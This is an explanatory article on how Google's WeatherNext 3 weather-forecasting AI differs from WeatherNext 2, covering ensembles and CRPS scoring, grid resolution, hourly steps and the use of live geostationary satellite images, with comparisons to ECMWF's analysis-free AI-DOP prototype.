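# How WeatherNext 3 improves on Google's WeatherNext 2 weather model

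## How global forecasts are made, and what WeatherNext 2 did

WeatherNext 3 is a global weather forecasting model that Google DeepMind and Google Research announced on 3 September 2026. It is a neural network that predicts the weather using patterns it learned from decades of past weather, whereas a conventional forecasting program solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. It makes 64 different forecasts from a single starting point, each reaching up to 15 days ahead. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) lists Search, Gemini and Maps among the products that use its forecasts.

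WeatherNext 2 was already a strong model, but it depended on physics-based forecasting. A European weather centre's software produced the starting state for each forecast and nearly all of the network's training data. Much of what is new in WeatherNext 3 reduces that dependence, and is hard to understand without knowing roughly how conventional forecasts are made.

### From observations to a local forecast

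Forecasts start with measurements from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations. Slides from a Google DeepMind talk list 800 million observations a day and about 20 satellites from five agencies. A forecasting program needs a value for every variable at every point of its grid, but the observations leave large gaps. Few instruments sit in the open ocean or ten kilometres up, and satellites measure radiation, from which forecasters have to infer temperature and humidity.

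Data assimilation fills the gaps between observations. The weather centre takes a short forecast made a few hours earlier, which has a value everywhere, and adjusts it towards the new observations, giving more weight at each location to whichever it expects to be more accurate. The result is the analysis, a gridded best estimate of the atmosphere at one moment. Where observations are sparse, the analysis comes mostly from the model forecast.

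The program then produces the forecast by advancing the analysis through time in small steps. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body whose forecasts are the standard of comparison for most others, runs a high-resolution forecast called HRES. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, the paper behind WeatherNext 2, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) use the first frame of HRES, before the program has moved the weather forward, and call it HRES-fc0. It is produced for 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC each day and uses observations from up to three hours before or after those times. Both WeatherNext models take their starting state from HRES.

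Forecasters usually give grid spacing in degrees. One degree of latitude is about 111 km, so 0.25° is about 28 km and 0.1° is about 11 km, which Google and others round to 25 and 10. The same angle covers less east-west distance towards the poles, and at 60° north it covers half as much as at the equator. A global 0.25° grid has a little over a million points. HRES uses a grid of roughly 0.1°, which has about six times as many points.

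Even a 10 km grid square can contain a valley and the ridge above it, but the model gives one temperature for the whole square. The last stage, post-processing, therefore corrects the forecast for particular places. Some corrections adjust for height. Air cools by roughly 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so if the land in a grid square averages 800 m above sea level and a town in it lies at 300 m, a forecaster adds about 3 °C for the town. Other corrections are statistical. A weather service compares years of old forecasts with the readings of one station. If the forecasts ran a degree too warm there on clear winter nights, for example, the service subtracts a degree from new forecasts for such nights. Meteorologists have worked this way since at least the 1970s, mostly as a separate step after the global model has finished.

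An AI model also needs a long record to learn from. ECMWF's old operational analyses are awkward for this because the centre keeps upgrading its software, so an analysis from 2005 differs from one from 2020 partly because the software changed. A reanalysis avoids this problem by running a single version of the software over all the old observations. ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, uses the version that was in operation for most of 2016, and gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour over many decades. It has been the standard training material for AI weather models. Ars Technica's *Update to Google’s AI weather model improves forecast accuracy* (2026) describes a reanalysis as "a sort of model of its own". A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns ECMWF's reconstruction of the weather, including its errors.

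### Ensembles and how to score them

Every analysis has small errors in the starting state, and they grow as a forecast runs. This makes a single forecast less useful at longer lead times, where lead time is the time from the start of the forecast to the moment being predicted. Weather centres therefore run an ensemble of many forecasts, called members, from nearly the same starting state. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, ENS, has 50 members with slightly altered starting states and one with the unaltered state. If 20 of 50 members predict rain in Lyon on Thursday, the forecast probability of rain is 40%.

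Scoring an ensemble is less obvious than scoring a single number. Suppose a thermometer reads 21 °C. An ensemble that ranged from 10 to 32 °C included the right answer but was nearly useless, and one whose members all sat at 24 °C was precise and wrong. The usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), on which lower is better. For $m$ members $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and an observed value $y$ it is

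$$\text{CRPS} = A - \frac{B}{2}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|x_i - y|, \qquad B = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}|x_i - x_j|.$$

The formula gives the mean distance of the members from the observation, minus half the mean distance between members. The second mean includes all pairs, even each member paired with itself at distance zero.

If the observed temperature is 21 °C and two members forecast 20 and 23 °C, their distances from the observation are 1 and 2 °C, which average 1.5 °C. Pairing each member with itself and with the other gives distances of 0, 3, 3 and 0 °C, which also average 1.5 °C. Half of this second average is subtracted from the first, so the score is 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 °C. Forecasts of 23 and 24 °C score worse because they are less accurate and overconfident. Their distances from the observation are 2 and 3 °C, which average 2.5 °C, and because they are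 only 1 °C apart, the subtraction is just 0.25 °C, for a score of 2.25 °C.

More spread does not by itself improve the score. Two members both at 21.5 °C would have scored 0.5, better than the pair at 20 and 23. But an ensemble whose members are close together every day scores badly on the days it misses, and over many forecasts the ensemble whose spread matches the real uncertainty gets the lowest average score. With only one member, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error, so the score can also compare ensembles with single forecasts.

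A variant called the "fair" CRPS leaves out the pairing of each member with itself, so it divides by $m(m-1)$ instead of $m^2$ in $B$. It estimates the score that an infinitely large ensemble would get. In the example, it gives 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second. Alet and colleagues trained their networks with the fair version but scored the finished ensemble with the all-pairs version, because the fair formula assumes that the members are independent draws, and theirs were not quite independent, for a reason explained below. With dozens of members, the two versions nearly agree.

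### The design of WeatherNext 2

Google traces the WeatherNext line back to GraphCast, released in November 2023, which made a single forecast from each starting point. GenCast followed in December 2024 and produced an ensemble of 50 forecasts in 12-hour steps. It was a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators. At each step, it started with random noise and refined it into a weather map over repeated passes, which made it accurate but comparatively slow.

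WeatherNext 2 runs its network once per forecast step. Alet and colleagues call its design a Functional Generative Network (FGN). The network takes in two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the later one. That prediction becomes the newest input for the next step, and 60 steps make a 15-day forecast. Each predicted state has 84 values at every point of the 0.25° grid, or about 87 million in total. The 84 values are six quantities, including temperature, humidity and wind, at each of 13 heights, plus six quantities at the surface.

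Within each step, the network works in three stages. First, an encoder maps the information at the grid points onto a much sparser mesh. The designers build this mesh from an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, by splitting every triangle into four, six times over. The resulting 40,962 nodes are spaced almost evenly around the globe, whereas the points of a latitude-longitude grid crowd together near the poles. Next, a processor of 24 layers does most of the forecasting by passing information between nearby nodes. Finally, a decoder maps the result back to the grid.

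The network described so far would always give the same output for the same input, but an ensemble needs forecasts that differ. FGN therefore uses a noise vector, a list of 32 random numbers that the program draws anew for each ensemble member at each step. The vector goes into the network's normalisation layers, which bring signals to a common scale and then stretch and shift them. In FGN, the noise determines how much they are stretched and shifted, so each new vector produces a slightly different network. Google's product announcement, *WeatherNext 2* (2025), describes this as injecting noise "directly into the model architecture".

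The same 32 random numbers affect the forecast everywhere on Earth at once. The training score is calculated for one place and one variable at a time (the "marginals"), so in principle a model could score well and still produce nonsense maps. If each town had a separate model with accurate odds for its own temperature, a member assembled from them might have Paris in a heatwave and Versailles, next door, in a cold spell. Such maps would be no good for estimating the rain over a whole river basin or the output of a wind farm. Because FGN has only 32 random numbers to account for all the variation in 87 million outputs, Alet and colleagues conjecture that the easiest way for the network to do well in every place is to learn how the weather in different places is related. They say that nothing guarantees this. Their tests on areas from 120 km to over 3,800 km across mostly support the conjecture,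 though single members do contain visible flaws.

The noise vector represents the randomness that remains once the network has its inputs, since no analysis describes the atmosphere completely. The network itself is another source of uncertainty, because training it again from different random initial values produces a somewhat different network, and no one can know in advance which version is right. Google therefore trained four networks separately, with about 180 million parameters each, and each supplies an equal share of the ensemble members. In the paper's tests, each network supplied 14 members, for 56 in all, while the WeatherNext 2 product issues 64. These fixed shares break the independence that the fair CRPS assumes.

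The networks first trained on ERA5 data for 1979 to early 2018, on a 1° grid and then on a 0.25° grid. They finished training on HRES-fc0, which goes back only to 2016 but is the model's input in daily use, because ERA5 is not available in real time. At each training step, a network made two forecasts with different noise vectors, and the training program adjusted it to lower the pair's fair CRPS. In the last stage, the networks forecast up to eight steps, or two days, ahead by using their own output as input, so that they learned to handle their own errors.

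On 2023 data, which the networks were not trained on, FGN had a lower CRPS than GenCast for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, by 6.5% on average. It also made each 15-day forecast eight times faster. The reference for the scores was again HRES-fc0, so they measure how well each model predicts ECMWF's analyses, not how well it matches thermometer or rain gauge readings.

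### Release and paper dates

Google's pages give more than one date for each model. The FGN paper appeared as a preprint in June 2025, and Google's *Release notes* (2026) list WeatherNext 2 under that month. Their entry for 3 October 2025 records the first public version of the developer documentation, with WeatherNext 2 data on two Google platforms and a "soft launch" on a third. Google announced WeatherNext 2 as a product on 17 November 2025.

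The release notes date WeatherNext 3 to 31 August 2026, three days before the public announcement on 3 September. The technical paper, *WeatherNext 3* (2026), is also dated 3 September. DeepMind's publications page lists the paper with a differently worded abstract, but the claims are much the same and nothing there suggests a later edition.

### What WeatherNext 2 left to fix

The abstract of *WeatherNext 3* identifies two faults in earlier AI models. The models resolve less detail in space and time than the best physics-based models, and they use only analysis data, both for training and as the starting point for forecasts. Analysis data can be old or wrong, and these two problems need different remedies.

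The coarse grid is the most obvious of these weaknesses. WeatherNext 2 used a 0.25° grid, while ECMWF's physics-based forecasts had long used one of about 0.1°, so the AI model's maps showed less detail along coasts and in mountains even though it scored better on average. Its six-hour steps were also coarse, since a thunderstorm can form, flood a street and dissipate between two of them. Google advertised predictions "down to the hour" at the product launch, but the release notes list WeatherNext 2 with six-hour steps.

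A network trained on an analysis also learns its errors, and more training does not help because the errors are part of the target. Rain is the worst case. HRES counts rain from the start of each forecast, so its opening frame contains none. Alet and colleagues therefore had their model predict rain without receiving any as input, and took the training values from ERA5. They kept precipitation out of their main results, citing a "lack of confidence in the quality of ground-truth precipitation data". That was sensible for a research paper, but doubtful rain data is a bigger problem for a product that people use to plan their day. The WeatherNext 2 that Google put into service did not learn from analysis data alone, since it was also trained on historical records of tropical cyclones, but its data for rain and ground-level temperature came only from ECMWF.

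The last weakness is that WeatherNext 2 starts from old data. ECMWF needs hours to collect observations and turn them into an analysis, a lag Google puts at six hours. New analyses come only every six hours, so the data behind a forecast were about six to twelve hours old when anyone could use it. This matters little for the weather several days ahead, but a line of storms that formed an hour ago is missing from the data. Google says in its announcement of WeatherNext 3 that the lag "can lead to biases" in rain and surface temperature, but delay and bias are better treated as separate problems, because even a fresh analysis can have the rainfall wrong. Live satellite images can make up for some of the delay, but correcting the network's errors in rainfall or valley temperatures takes different training data.

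## Grid spacing and time steps: what became finer and what did not

In its announcement, Google describes the output of WeatherNext 3 as "roughly five times sharper" than that of WeatherNext 2. The factor of five comes from comparing the old 25 km grid with the finest new one, a 5 km grid used for only two variables. Google's developer page *Benefits and limitations* gives a more careful range of "2.5× to 5×", which applies only near the surface because the grid for the upper atmosphere has not become finer.

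### Resolution by variable

The 0.05° grid has only two variables, air temperature and dewpoint, both at the standard height of 2 m. Dewpoint, a measure of humidity, is the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense. Both forecasts come from the station head, a part of the network that was trained on weather-station readings and uses local ground height to add detail finer than 0.1°. Google also publishes a separate 0.1° forecast of the same two variables, which the network learned to make from ECMWF data.

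The other surface variables have a 0.1° grid, 2.5 times finer than before. They include wind at 10 m and 100 m, sea-level pressure, sea surface temperature, rain and snow, cloud and sunlight. Google's *WeatherNext forecasts on Earth Engine* lists 19 hourly variables at this spacing, including the 0.1° versions of temperature and dewpoint.

Higher up, the model predicts six quantities at each of 13 heights, as WeatherNext 2 did, and all 78 of these fields stay at 0.25°. Wind at 10 m and at turbine height is on the 10 km grid, so the 25 km that the announcement gives for "atmospheric variables, like wind speed" applies only to wind higher up.

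The abstract of *WeatherNext 3* describes the model's resolution as "on par with physics-based global models" and specifies 0.1° for single-level variables, those without a separate value at each height. ECMWF's physics-based model uses its grid of about 9 km at every height, so the two models' resolutions are comparable only for single-level variables. A 25 km grid is fine enough for high-altitude pressure patterns and the jet stream, which extend over hundreds or thousands of kilometres, but it loses more detail in humidity and vertical air motion, which can change over much shorter distances.

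### How many points the grids have

A 0.25° grid has 1,440 points on each circle of latitude and 721 circles, counting both poles, or about 1.04 million points. A 0.1° grid has 3,600 points on each of 1,801 circles, or 6.48 million, and a 0.05° grid has 7,200 points on each of 3,601 circles, or 25.9 million. Going from 0.25° to 0.05° gives five times as many points on each circle and about five times as many circles, so the total grows about 25-fold. For the variables that went from 0.25° to 0.1°, it grows about sixfold.

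Hourly values multiply the output further. For every six hours of forecast, one ensemble member of WeatherNext 2's research version contained about 87 million numbers. The variables that Google publishes for WeatherNext 3 work out to about 80 million numbers for the upper atmosphere, 740 million for the 0.1° grid and 310 million for the two station-trained variables. The total is over a billion, more than 90% of it surface data.

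A grid with more points does not necessarily contain proportionally more information. For example, all 3,600 points in the 0.1° grid's row at the North Pole are the same place. The network's internal mesh is also no finer than in WeatherNext 2. The processor still uses 40,962 nodes, with neighbouring nodes roughly 120 km apart. There are about 25 points of the 0.25° grid for each node, and about 158 points of the 0.1° grid. Finer detail can still reach the output, because each node holds many numbers describing its surroundings and the decoder also receives information that stayed on the grid. But unlike a physics-based model, the network does not calculate how weather moves from one 10 km square to the next.

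### The smallest feature a model gets right

Even in a physics-based model, a feature has to be several grid squares wide before the model can represent it properly. On a grid with 10 km spacing, for example, a wave in the wind that measures 20 km from crest to crest shows up at full strength if the grid points fall on the crests and troughs, but disappears if they fall halfway between. A model needs more points per wave to get its shape right and to move it at the right speed.

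ECMWF's *Rationale for high resolution* puts the smallest wavelength a model can resolve at four to six times the grid spacing, and warns that the centre's 9 km grid may miss anything shorter than about 45 km. UCAR, a US university consortium that trains forecasters, teaches a stricter rule, that a feature must be about seven grid spacings across to look somewhat realistic, though coasts and mountains can produce crude features at about four. Together, the two rules give a limit of roughly 110 to 195 km for a 0.25° grid and 45 to 80 km for a 0.1° grid. The shape of a single thunderstorm in a 10 km forecast therefore deserves little trust.

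AI models can fall short of these limits because some training methods reward blurred forecasts. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the "double penalty" for a misplaced storm, which counts as an error both where the storm was forecast and where it occurred. If a storm of strength 1 is equally likely to hit either of two towns, a forecast that picks one town has a squared error, summed over both towns, of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, or 1 on average. A forecast of strength 0.5 in both towns always has a squared error of 0.5, so it scores better, even though neither town will get a storm of that strength.

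To measure the blurring, Kasteleyn and colleagues split the wind field into waves of different lengths and compare the energy at each length with that in a reference dataset:

$$R(k) = \frac{\bar{E}_{\text{forecast}}(k)}{\bar{E}_{\text{reference}}(k)}$$

The wavenumber $k$ is roughly the number of waves that fit around the globe, and the bars mark averages over many forecasts. The effective resolution is the wavelength at which $R$ drops below 0.5 and stays there for five wavenumbers in a row. A model with a 28 km grid could have an effective resolution of several hundred kilometres. *WeatherNext 3* does not report the effective resolution of either Google model.

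An ensemble can represent uncertainty through differences between its members, so each member can be less blurred. In the two-town example, half the members can put a full-strength storm in one town and the other half can put it in the other, and the ensemble still gives the right odds. Google says that individual members of WeatherNext 2 and 3 keep sharper structures than its older single-forecast model did.

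Sharp structures in a forecast can still be wrong. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared the energy in 2025 forecasts from FGN, the design behind WeatherNext 2, with the energy in HRES-fc0, the ECMWF starting state. At the smallest scales, FGN had more energy than HRES-fc0 in both wind and pressure, and the excess in pressure grew with lead time. This would count as good resolution under Kasteleyn and colleagues' test, since $R$ stays above 0.5, but a forecast with more fine detail than its reference probably contains some false detail.

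A test at shared grid points gives better evidence that the 0.1° grid helps. The 0.25° and 0.1° grids share points every 0.5°, where comparing the models needs no interpolation. When *WeatherNext 3* scores both models only at those points, WeatherNext 2's disadvantage shrinks, mainly for 2 m temperature and sea-level pressure early in the forecast. Part of the disadvantage therefore came from its coarser grid. However, the reference is again ECMWF's own data, so the test shows only that the new model reproduces ECMWF's finer detail.

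### Hourly steps

"Hourly" can mean two things in descriptions of WeatherNext 3. A forecast with hourly steps gives separate values for 13:00, 14:00 and so on. A model with hourly starts begins a new forecast every hour from newer data. The hourly starts, which rely on live satellite images, are new in WeatherNext 3, but WeatherNext 2 already had hourly steps for some variables.

The main WeatherNext 2 network forecast in six-hour steps. Google trained a second network of the same design to predict the five hours in between. Google's specification lists the first five hours of HRES forecasts as the second network's training data, since ECMWF produces HRES analyses only every six hours. This network made possible the hourly predictions that Google advertised when it launched WeatherNext 2.

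Customers could get the hourly version, which covered 13 variables, through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for running AI models. Seven variables were at the surface: temperature, sea-level pressure, sea surface temperature, and the east-west and north-south parts of the wind at 10 m and 100 m. The other six were temperature and geopotential (a measure of the height of a pressure level) at altitudes of about 5.5 km and 9 km, and the two parts of the wind at a pressure level close to the ground.

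Rain was not among them, and Google's ready-made WeatherNext 2 dataset on Earth Engine, its platform for map data, had only six-hour steps for every variable. Anyone who wanted hourly values from that dataset had to estimate them. Open-Meteo, the weather-data service behind the *Google WeatherNext API*, spreads each six-hour rain total over the six hours. This cannot recover the timing, because a total of 12 mm could be steady rain at 2 mm an hour or a single cloudburst.

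WeatherNext 3 uses one network for the whole forecast. It still advances six hours at a time, but each step produces all six hourly values together. The network treats the temperatures at 13:00 and 14:00 as separate variables rather than calculating the second from the first. All the surface variables, including rain, now have hourly values.

Hardly anything has changed in the upper atmosphere. WeatherNext 3 predicts only six of the 78 fields there hourly, the same six that WeatherNext 2's second network supplied, and still predicts the other 72 every six hours. Google's specification for WeatherNext 3 lists the time step as one hour and omits this exception.

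### How far ahead each forecast reaches

Of WeatherNext 3's 24 daily runs, only the four that start at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC reach 15 days. The other twenty stop at 48 hours and, according to Google's guide to the stored data, contain only surface variables. Google's release notes describe "hourly updates out to 15 days (360 hours)", which is correct if "updates" means time steps, but most readers will take it to mean new forecasts.

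On a Monday morning, the forecast for Tuesday afternoon updates every hour, while the one for Friday updates every six hours, as it did with WeatherNext 2. Hourly updates would help Friday's forecast less, because fresher data help most in the first hours of a forecast.

### New variables

WeatherNext 3 adds forecasts of cloud cover, in total and for high, medium and low cloud. Open-Meteo had to estimate cloud cover from WeatherNext 2's humidity values. The new model also predicts the total sunlight reaching the ground and the part that arrives without being scattered. It gives three versions of hourly rain and snow, each trained on a different source.

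Dewpoint is new too. According to *WeatherNext 3*, WeatherNext 2 did not predict it, and it is missing from the WeatherNext 2 variable lists on both Earth Engine and Vertex AI. Google's table for customers who are switching models does list a WeatherNext 2 name for 2 m dewpoint, but this is probably an error.

Google trained the network on another sunlight variable, clear-sky direct radiation, but does not publish the forecasts. This variable measures the direct sunlight that would reach the ground without clouds. During development, its forecasts were much worse than expected. That is odd, because clouds are usually the hard part of predicting sunlight, and *WeatherNext 3* does not explain why the forecasts were poor.

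The release notes also list wind at 100 m, roughly the height of a wind turbine, among the additions. The research model that Alet and colleagues described lacked it, but Google had added it by the time WeatherNext 2 became a product. The Earth Engine dataset had both wind components every six hours, and the Vertex AI version had them hourly. WeatherNext 3 reduces the grid spacing from 25 to 10 km and publishes hourly values as standard.

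WeatherNext 3 also supplies wind speed directly. This is useful because Google now publishes only ensemble averages and percentiles on Earth Engine, and you can't calculate the average speed from the averages of the wind's east-west and north-south components. If one ensemble member has a 10 m/s wind from the west and another has a 10 m/s wind from the east, the components average to zero, but the average speed is 10 m/s.

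The following table compares the two models as Google offers them to customers.

| | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherNext 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m temperature | 0.25° | 0.05° (station-trained) and 0.1° |
| 2 m dewpoint | None | 0.05° (station-trained) and 0.1° |
| Wind at 10 m and 100 m, sea-level pressure, sea surface temperature | 0.25° | 0.1° |
| Rain and snow | 0.25°, six-hour totals | 0.1°, hourly totals in three versions |
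| Cloud cover and sunlight | None | 0.1° |
| Upper atmosphere (78 fields) | 0.25° | 0.25° |
| Time step, surface | 6 hours; 1 hour for seven variables on Vertex AI | 1 hour |
| Time step, upper atmosphere | 6 hours; 1 hour for six fields on Vertex AI | 6 hours; network also predicts the same six fields hourly |
| New forecasts per day | 4 | 24 |
| Forecast length | 15 days | 15 days for four runs, 48 hours for twenty |
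| Ensemble members | 64 | 64 |

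## Live satellite images and hourly starts

The newest starting point available to WeatherNext 2 was ECMWF's latest analysis. WeatherNext 3 also takes in live satellite images, which Ars Technica called the biggest change in the new version. The images let the model start a new forecast every hour, but they contain no direct measurements of wind or pressure, so it still depends on ECMWF for much of its starting state.

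### Why the newest analysis is 6 to 12 hours old

ECMWF's analysis for 06 UTC uses observations made as late as 09 UTC, since a reading taken shortly after 06:00 still helps to work out what the weather was at 06:00. According to *WeatherNext 3*, ECMWF then takes about three more hours to produce and publish the result. The analysis therefore appears at about 12 UTC, already six hours old. It is twelve hours old by the time the next one replaces it at about 18 UTC.

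These ages count from the hour that the analysis describes. The analysis includes observations made up to three hours after that, so its latest observations can be as little as three hours old when it appears and about nine hours old when the next analysis replaces it.

*An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (Agrawal, Hassen and colleagues, 2025) points out that, because of this delay, the HRES prediction for one hour after its start comes out after that hour has passed. Anyone who wants an HRES forecast of rain in the coming hour has to use, at best, the prediction for seven hours after the start.

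### What the satellite images contain

A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 km above the equator and circles the Earth once a day, at the same rate as the Earth turns, so it stays above the same point. It can therefore photograph the same side of the planet many times an hour. Weather satellites in lower orbits carry better instruments for measuring temperature and humidity, but each one passes over most places only about twice a day.

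Google combines images from six geostationary satellites into one near-global mosaic, using a method from Agrawal and colleagues' work on an earlier rain model. The satellites are the American GOES-18 and GOES-19, the European Meteosat-9 and Meteosat-11, and the Japanese Himawari-8 and Himawari-9. The mosaic has a 0.1° grid. A new one comes out every hour, a little under an hour after the time it shows. Coverage is worst near the poles, which are out of view of satellites above the equator.

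Each mosaic has 11 channels, each recording radiation around one wavelength. The three with the shortest wavelengths (0.64, 0.86 and 1.6 micrometres) record reflected sunlight, so they are dark at night. By day they show the position and brightness of clouds, and the 1.6 micrometre channel helps to distinguish ice from water droplets. The 3.8 micrometre channel records both sunlight and heat, and the other seven, from 6.2 to 13.3 micrometres, record heat radiation day and night.

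The heat channels differ in how far down they reach. Clear air is almost transparent at about 11 micrometres, so the radiation there comes from the ground or from the top of a cloud. Higher cloud tops are colder, so a patch that cools quickly between images may be a growing thunderstorm. At 6.2 and 7.3 micrometres, water vapour absorbs most of the radiation from below, so these two channels show moisture in the upper and middle parts of the weather layer. Carbon dioxide absorbs strongly near 13.3 micrometres and is spread almost evenly through the air, so the strength of the radiation there depends mainly on air temperature and cloud height. *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) describes how forecasters use such absorption patterns to infer temperature and humidity.

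The mosaic has just 11 broad channels, so it shows only roughly how temperature and moisture change with height. It also shows little of the air beneath thick cloud, and rain has to be inferred from the cloud above it.

ECMWF's analysis already includes some information from geostationary satellites, but *WeatherNext 3* says that this information enters only indirectly and that some is lost in the process. One indirect method is to estimate winds from the movement of clouds between images. According to Modigliani and colleagues, ECMWF receives 800 million observations a day, of which about 60 million are available to its forecasting system. Infrared measurements affected by cloud, including those from rainy areas, are especially hard to use in conventional assimilation. A neural network can use the images directly and learn from past cases which patterns come before rain.

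### How the images and the analysis fit together

*WeatherNext 3* gives the example of a forecast that Google prepares at 14 UTC. The network receives six satellite mosaics, one for each hour from 08 UTC to 13 UTC, the latest available. It also needs the wind, pressure, temperature and humidity at every height at the time of the first mosaic. ECMWF makes no analysis for 08 UTC, and the newest available one is for 06 UTC, so Google uses the prediction for 08 UTC from the HRES forecast that started from the 06 UTC analysis.

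The hourly starts still depend on ECMWF's physics-based system. For an 08 UTC start, that system supplies both the analysis and the two-hour forecast that updates it. If the analysis had a low-pressure area in the wrong place, the forecast for 08 UTC probably would too. The satellite images may help the network correct the error, but they cannot replace the whole starting state.

The paper's overview diagram shows 12 satellite images going into the network, six for each of the two atmospheric states it takes as input. The two states are six hours apart. In the example shown, the earlier state is for 02 UTC and has images from 02 to 07 UTC, and the later state is for 08 UTC and has images from 08 to 13 UTC.

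The forecast officially starts at 08 UTC, and the network's first step covers the six hours from 09 to 14 UTC. The network already has images for all of these hours except the last. Most of the first step therefore reconstructs recent weather, and the network can adjust ECMWF's forecast to fit newer observations. This is close to data assimilation, although the network learned its own method.

The second step, which covers 15 to 20 UTC, is harder because there are no real satellite images from the hours just before it. The network therefore has to predict the images too. Each step produces all 11 channels for each of the next six hours, and these predicted images become input for the following step, along with the predicted wind, temperature and humidity. Without them, all the information from the real images would have to reach later steps through the other variables.

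The mosaics go back only to 2016, while the rest of the training data start decades earlier. For the years without images, Google filled each channel with its average value. The network was therefore trained partly without satellite images, but *WeatherNext 3* does not report how much accuracy the network's forecasts would lose if one of the satellites failed.

Google aims to deliver the hourly runs between the four main ones to its cloud storage 7 hours and 10 minutes after their official start, and to its other data platforms 15 minutes later. A run that starts at 08 UTC should arrive at 15:10, when its newest image is 2 hours and 10 minutes old. WeatherNext 2's 06 UTC run contains no observations from after 09 UTC. Its newest data are almost four hours old when the run arrives at 12:50, and almost ten hours old when the next run replaces it at 18:50.

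The official start time of a WeatherNext 3 forecast is therefore a poor indicator of how recent its data is. The 06 UTC run, which has the same official start time as WeatherNext 2's, includes satellite images up to 11 UTC. The four daily runs that reach 15 days also benefit from the satellite data.

### What hourly starts add to rain forecasts

To find out how much the hourly starts help, *WeatherNext 3* compares the model with the same network started only at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC. The test counts lead time from when a user can get the forecast, which it assumes is always seven hours after the official start.

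Suppose that at 16 UTC someone wants to know how much rain will fall in the hour ending at 18 UTC. The newest hourly run started at 09 UTC, so the network has to predict nine hours ahead. With six-hourly starts, the newest run is from 06 UTC, so the network has to predict twelve hours ahead. Hourly starts let the network predict three fewer hours ahead in this case, but the difference depends on the time of day.

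| Time when the user looks (UTC) | Newest run, hourly starts | Newest run, six-hourly starts | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | 06:00 | 06:00 | 0 hours |
| 14:00 | 07:00 | 06:00 | 1 hour |
| 15:00 | 08:00 | 06:00 | 2 hours |
| 16:00 | 09:00 | 06:00 | 3 hours |
| 17:00 | 10:00 | 06:00 | 4 hours |
| 18:00 | 11:00 | 06:00 | 5 hours |

At 19:00 the 12 UTC run becomes available to both versions, and the advantage drops back to zero. The advantage averages 2.5 hours over the cycle, which the paper gives as "roughly 3 hours".

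The version with hourly starts could predict rain two to three hours further ahead with the same CRPS, which is enough to matter to someone deciding whether to leave work before a storm. The improvement was greatest early in the forecast.

Both versions receive satellite images, so the test measures only the benefit of fresher starts. In the 16 UTC example, the six-hourly run has images up to 11 UTC and the hourly run has images up to 14 UTC. Their ECMWF data come from the same 06 UTC analysis, because the hourly run uses a three-hour HRES forecast made from it. The only newer observations in the hourly run are three satellite images. Measuring the full value of the images would require a comparison with a model trained without them, and *WeatherNext 3* reports no such test. It does cite the model's better humidity forecasts at higher altitudes as a hint that the images help.

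The gain is as large as the average advantage in freshness, which is a little surprising because the later starts have new cloud images but no new wind or pressure measurements. Perhaps the cloud images contain most of the new information that matters for rain over a few hours. The choice of reference data may also have helped. The test scores the forecasts against IMERG, NASA's global estimate of rain and snow, which itself relies partly on infrared satellite measurements. The newest images might therefore improve a forecast of IMERG more than a forecast of rain gauge measurements. The test doesn't include gauges, so it can't show whether this happened.

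Agrawal and colleagues come closer to measuring how much the satellite images help. Their model, Global MetNet, predicts rain for the next 12 hours in 15-minute steps, and Google already uses it in Search. They trained one version on satellite images together with HRES data and another on HRES data alone. They compared the two using the critical success index, which is the number of correct rain forecasts divided by the number of cases in which rain was forecast, observed or both, so a perfect score is 1.

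Over a year of tests from June 2023, the version with images scored higher at every lead time and every rain rate, though for drizzle the gap had narrowed by the twelfth hour. This fits the pattern in WeatherNext 3, where hourly starts help most early in the forecast. However, the two versions differed in more than the images. The version with images was also trained on ground radar and IMERG, while the other was trained on a single set of satellite rain measurements. The images were also hours newer than the HRES data, so the result reflects the benefit of fresher data as well as that of the images.

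### Forecasting without an analysis

ECMWF is developing a model that forecasts without an analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), published on 3 November, describes a real-time prototype of this model, AI-DOP ("Direct Observation Prediction"). It is trained only on past observations, without ERA5 or any other reanalysis. To start a forecast, it processes the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows.

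AI-DOP's inputs include microwave and infrared measurements from low-orbit satellites, and readings from weather stations, ships, buoys, balloons and aircraft. It does not yet use geostationary images directly, but it does use winds that other software has estimated from the movement of clouds and moisture. By contrast, geostationary images are the only raw observations WeatherNext 3 uses, and everything else comes through ECMWF's analysis.

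A model without an analysis still has to work out the current state of the atmosphere. Rivera (2026) explains in *Predecir el tiempo directamente desde las observaciones* that the network combines the scattered measurements into an internal set of numbers, which it learns to arrange in whatever way gives the best forecasts. These numbers need not correspond to temperature, wind or anything else a forecaster would recognise.

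The early results are good near the ground. *AI-DOP*, an article by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues in ECMWF's winter 2025/26 newsletter, compares an earlier version of the model with ECMWF's physics-based model for June 2022, using measurements as the reference. In the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, AI-DOP's typical error in 2 m temperature was 1.8 °C at the start, against 2.4 °C for the physics-based model, and it remained more accurate until day four. For 10 m wind, it was more accurate for all ten days. Higher up, the two were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, then the physics-based model did better.

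These figures make AI-DOP look somewhat better than it is. For the surface comparison, both models' forecasts were on a grid of about 30 km, much coarser than the one ECMWF normally uses, and a coarse grid makes a physics-based model less accurate near the ground. June is also a favourable month for AI-DOP, which had higher errors in winter. A newer version was competitive with the physics-based model on several measures over a full year of forecasts from 2021 and 2022, but Rivera warns that this doesn't prove the newer version equals ECMWF's current system.

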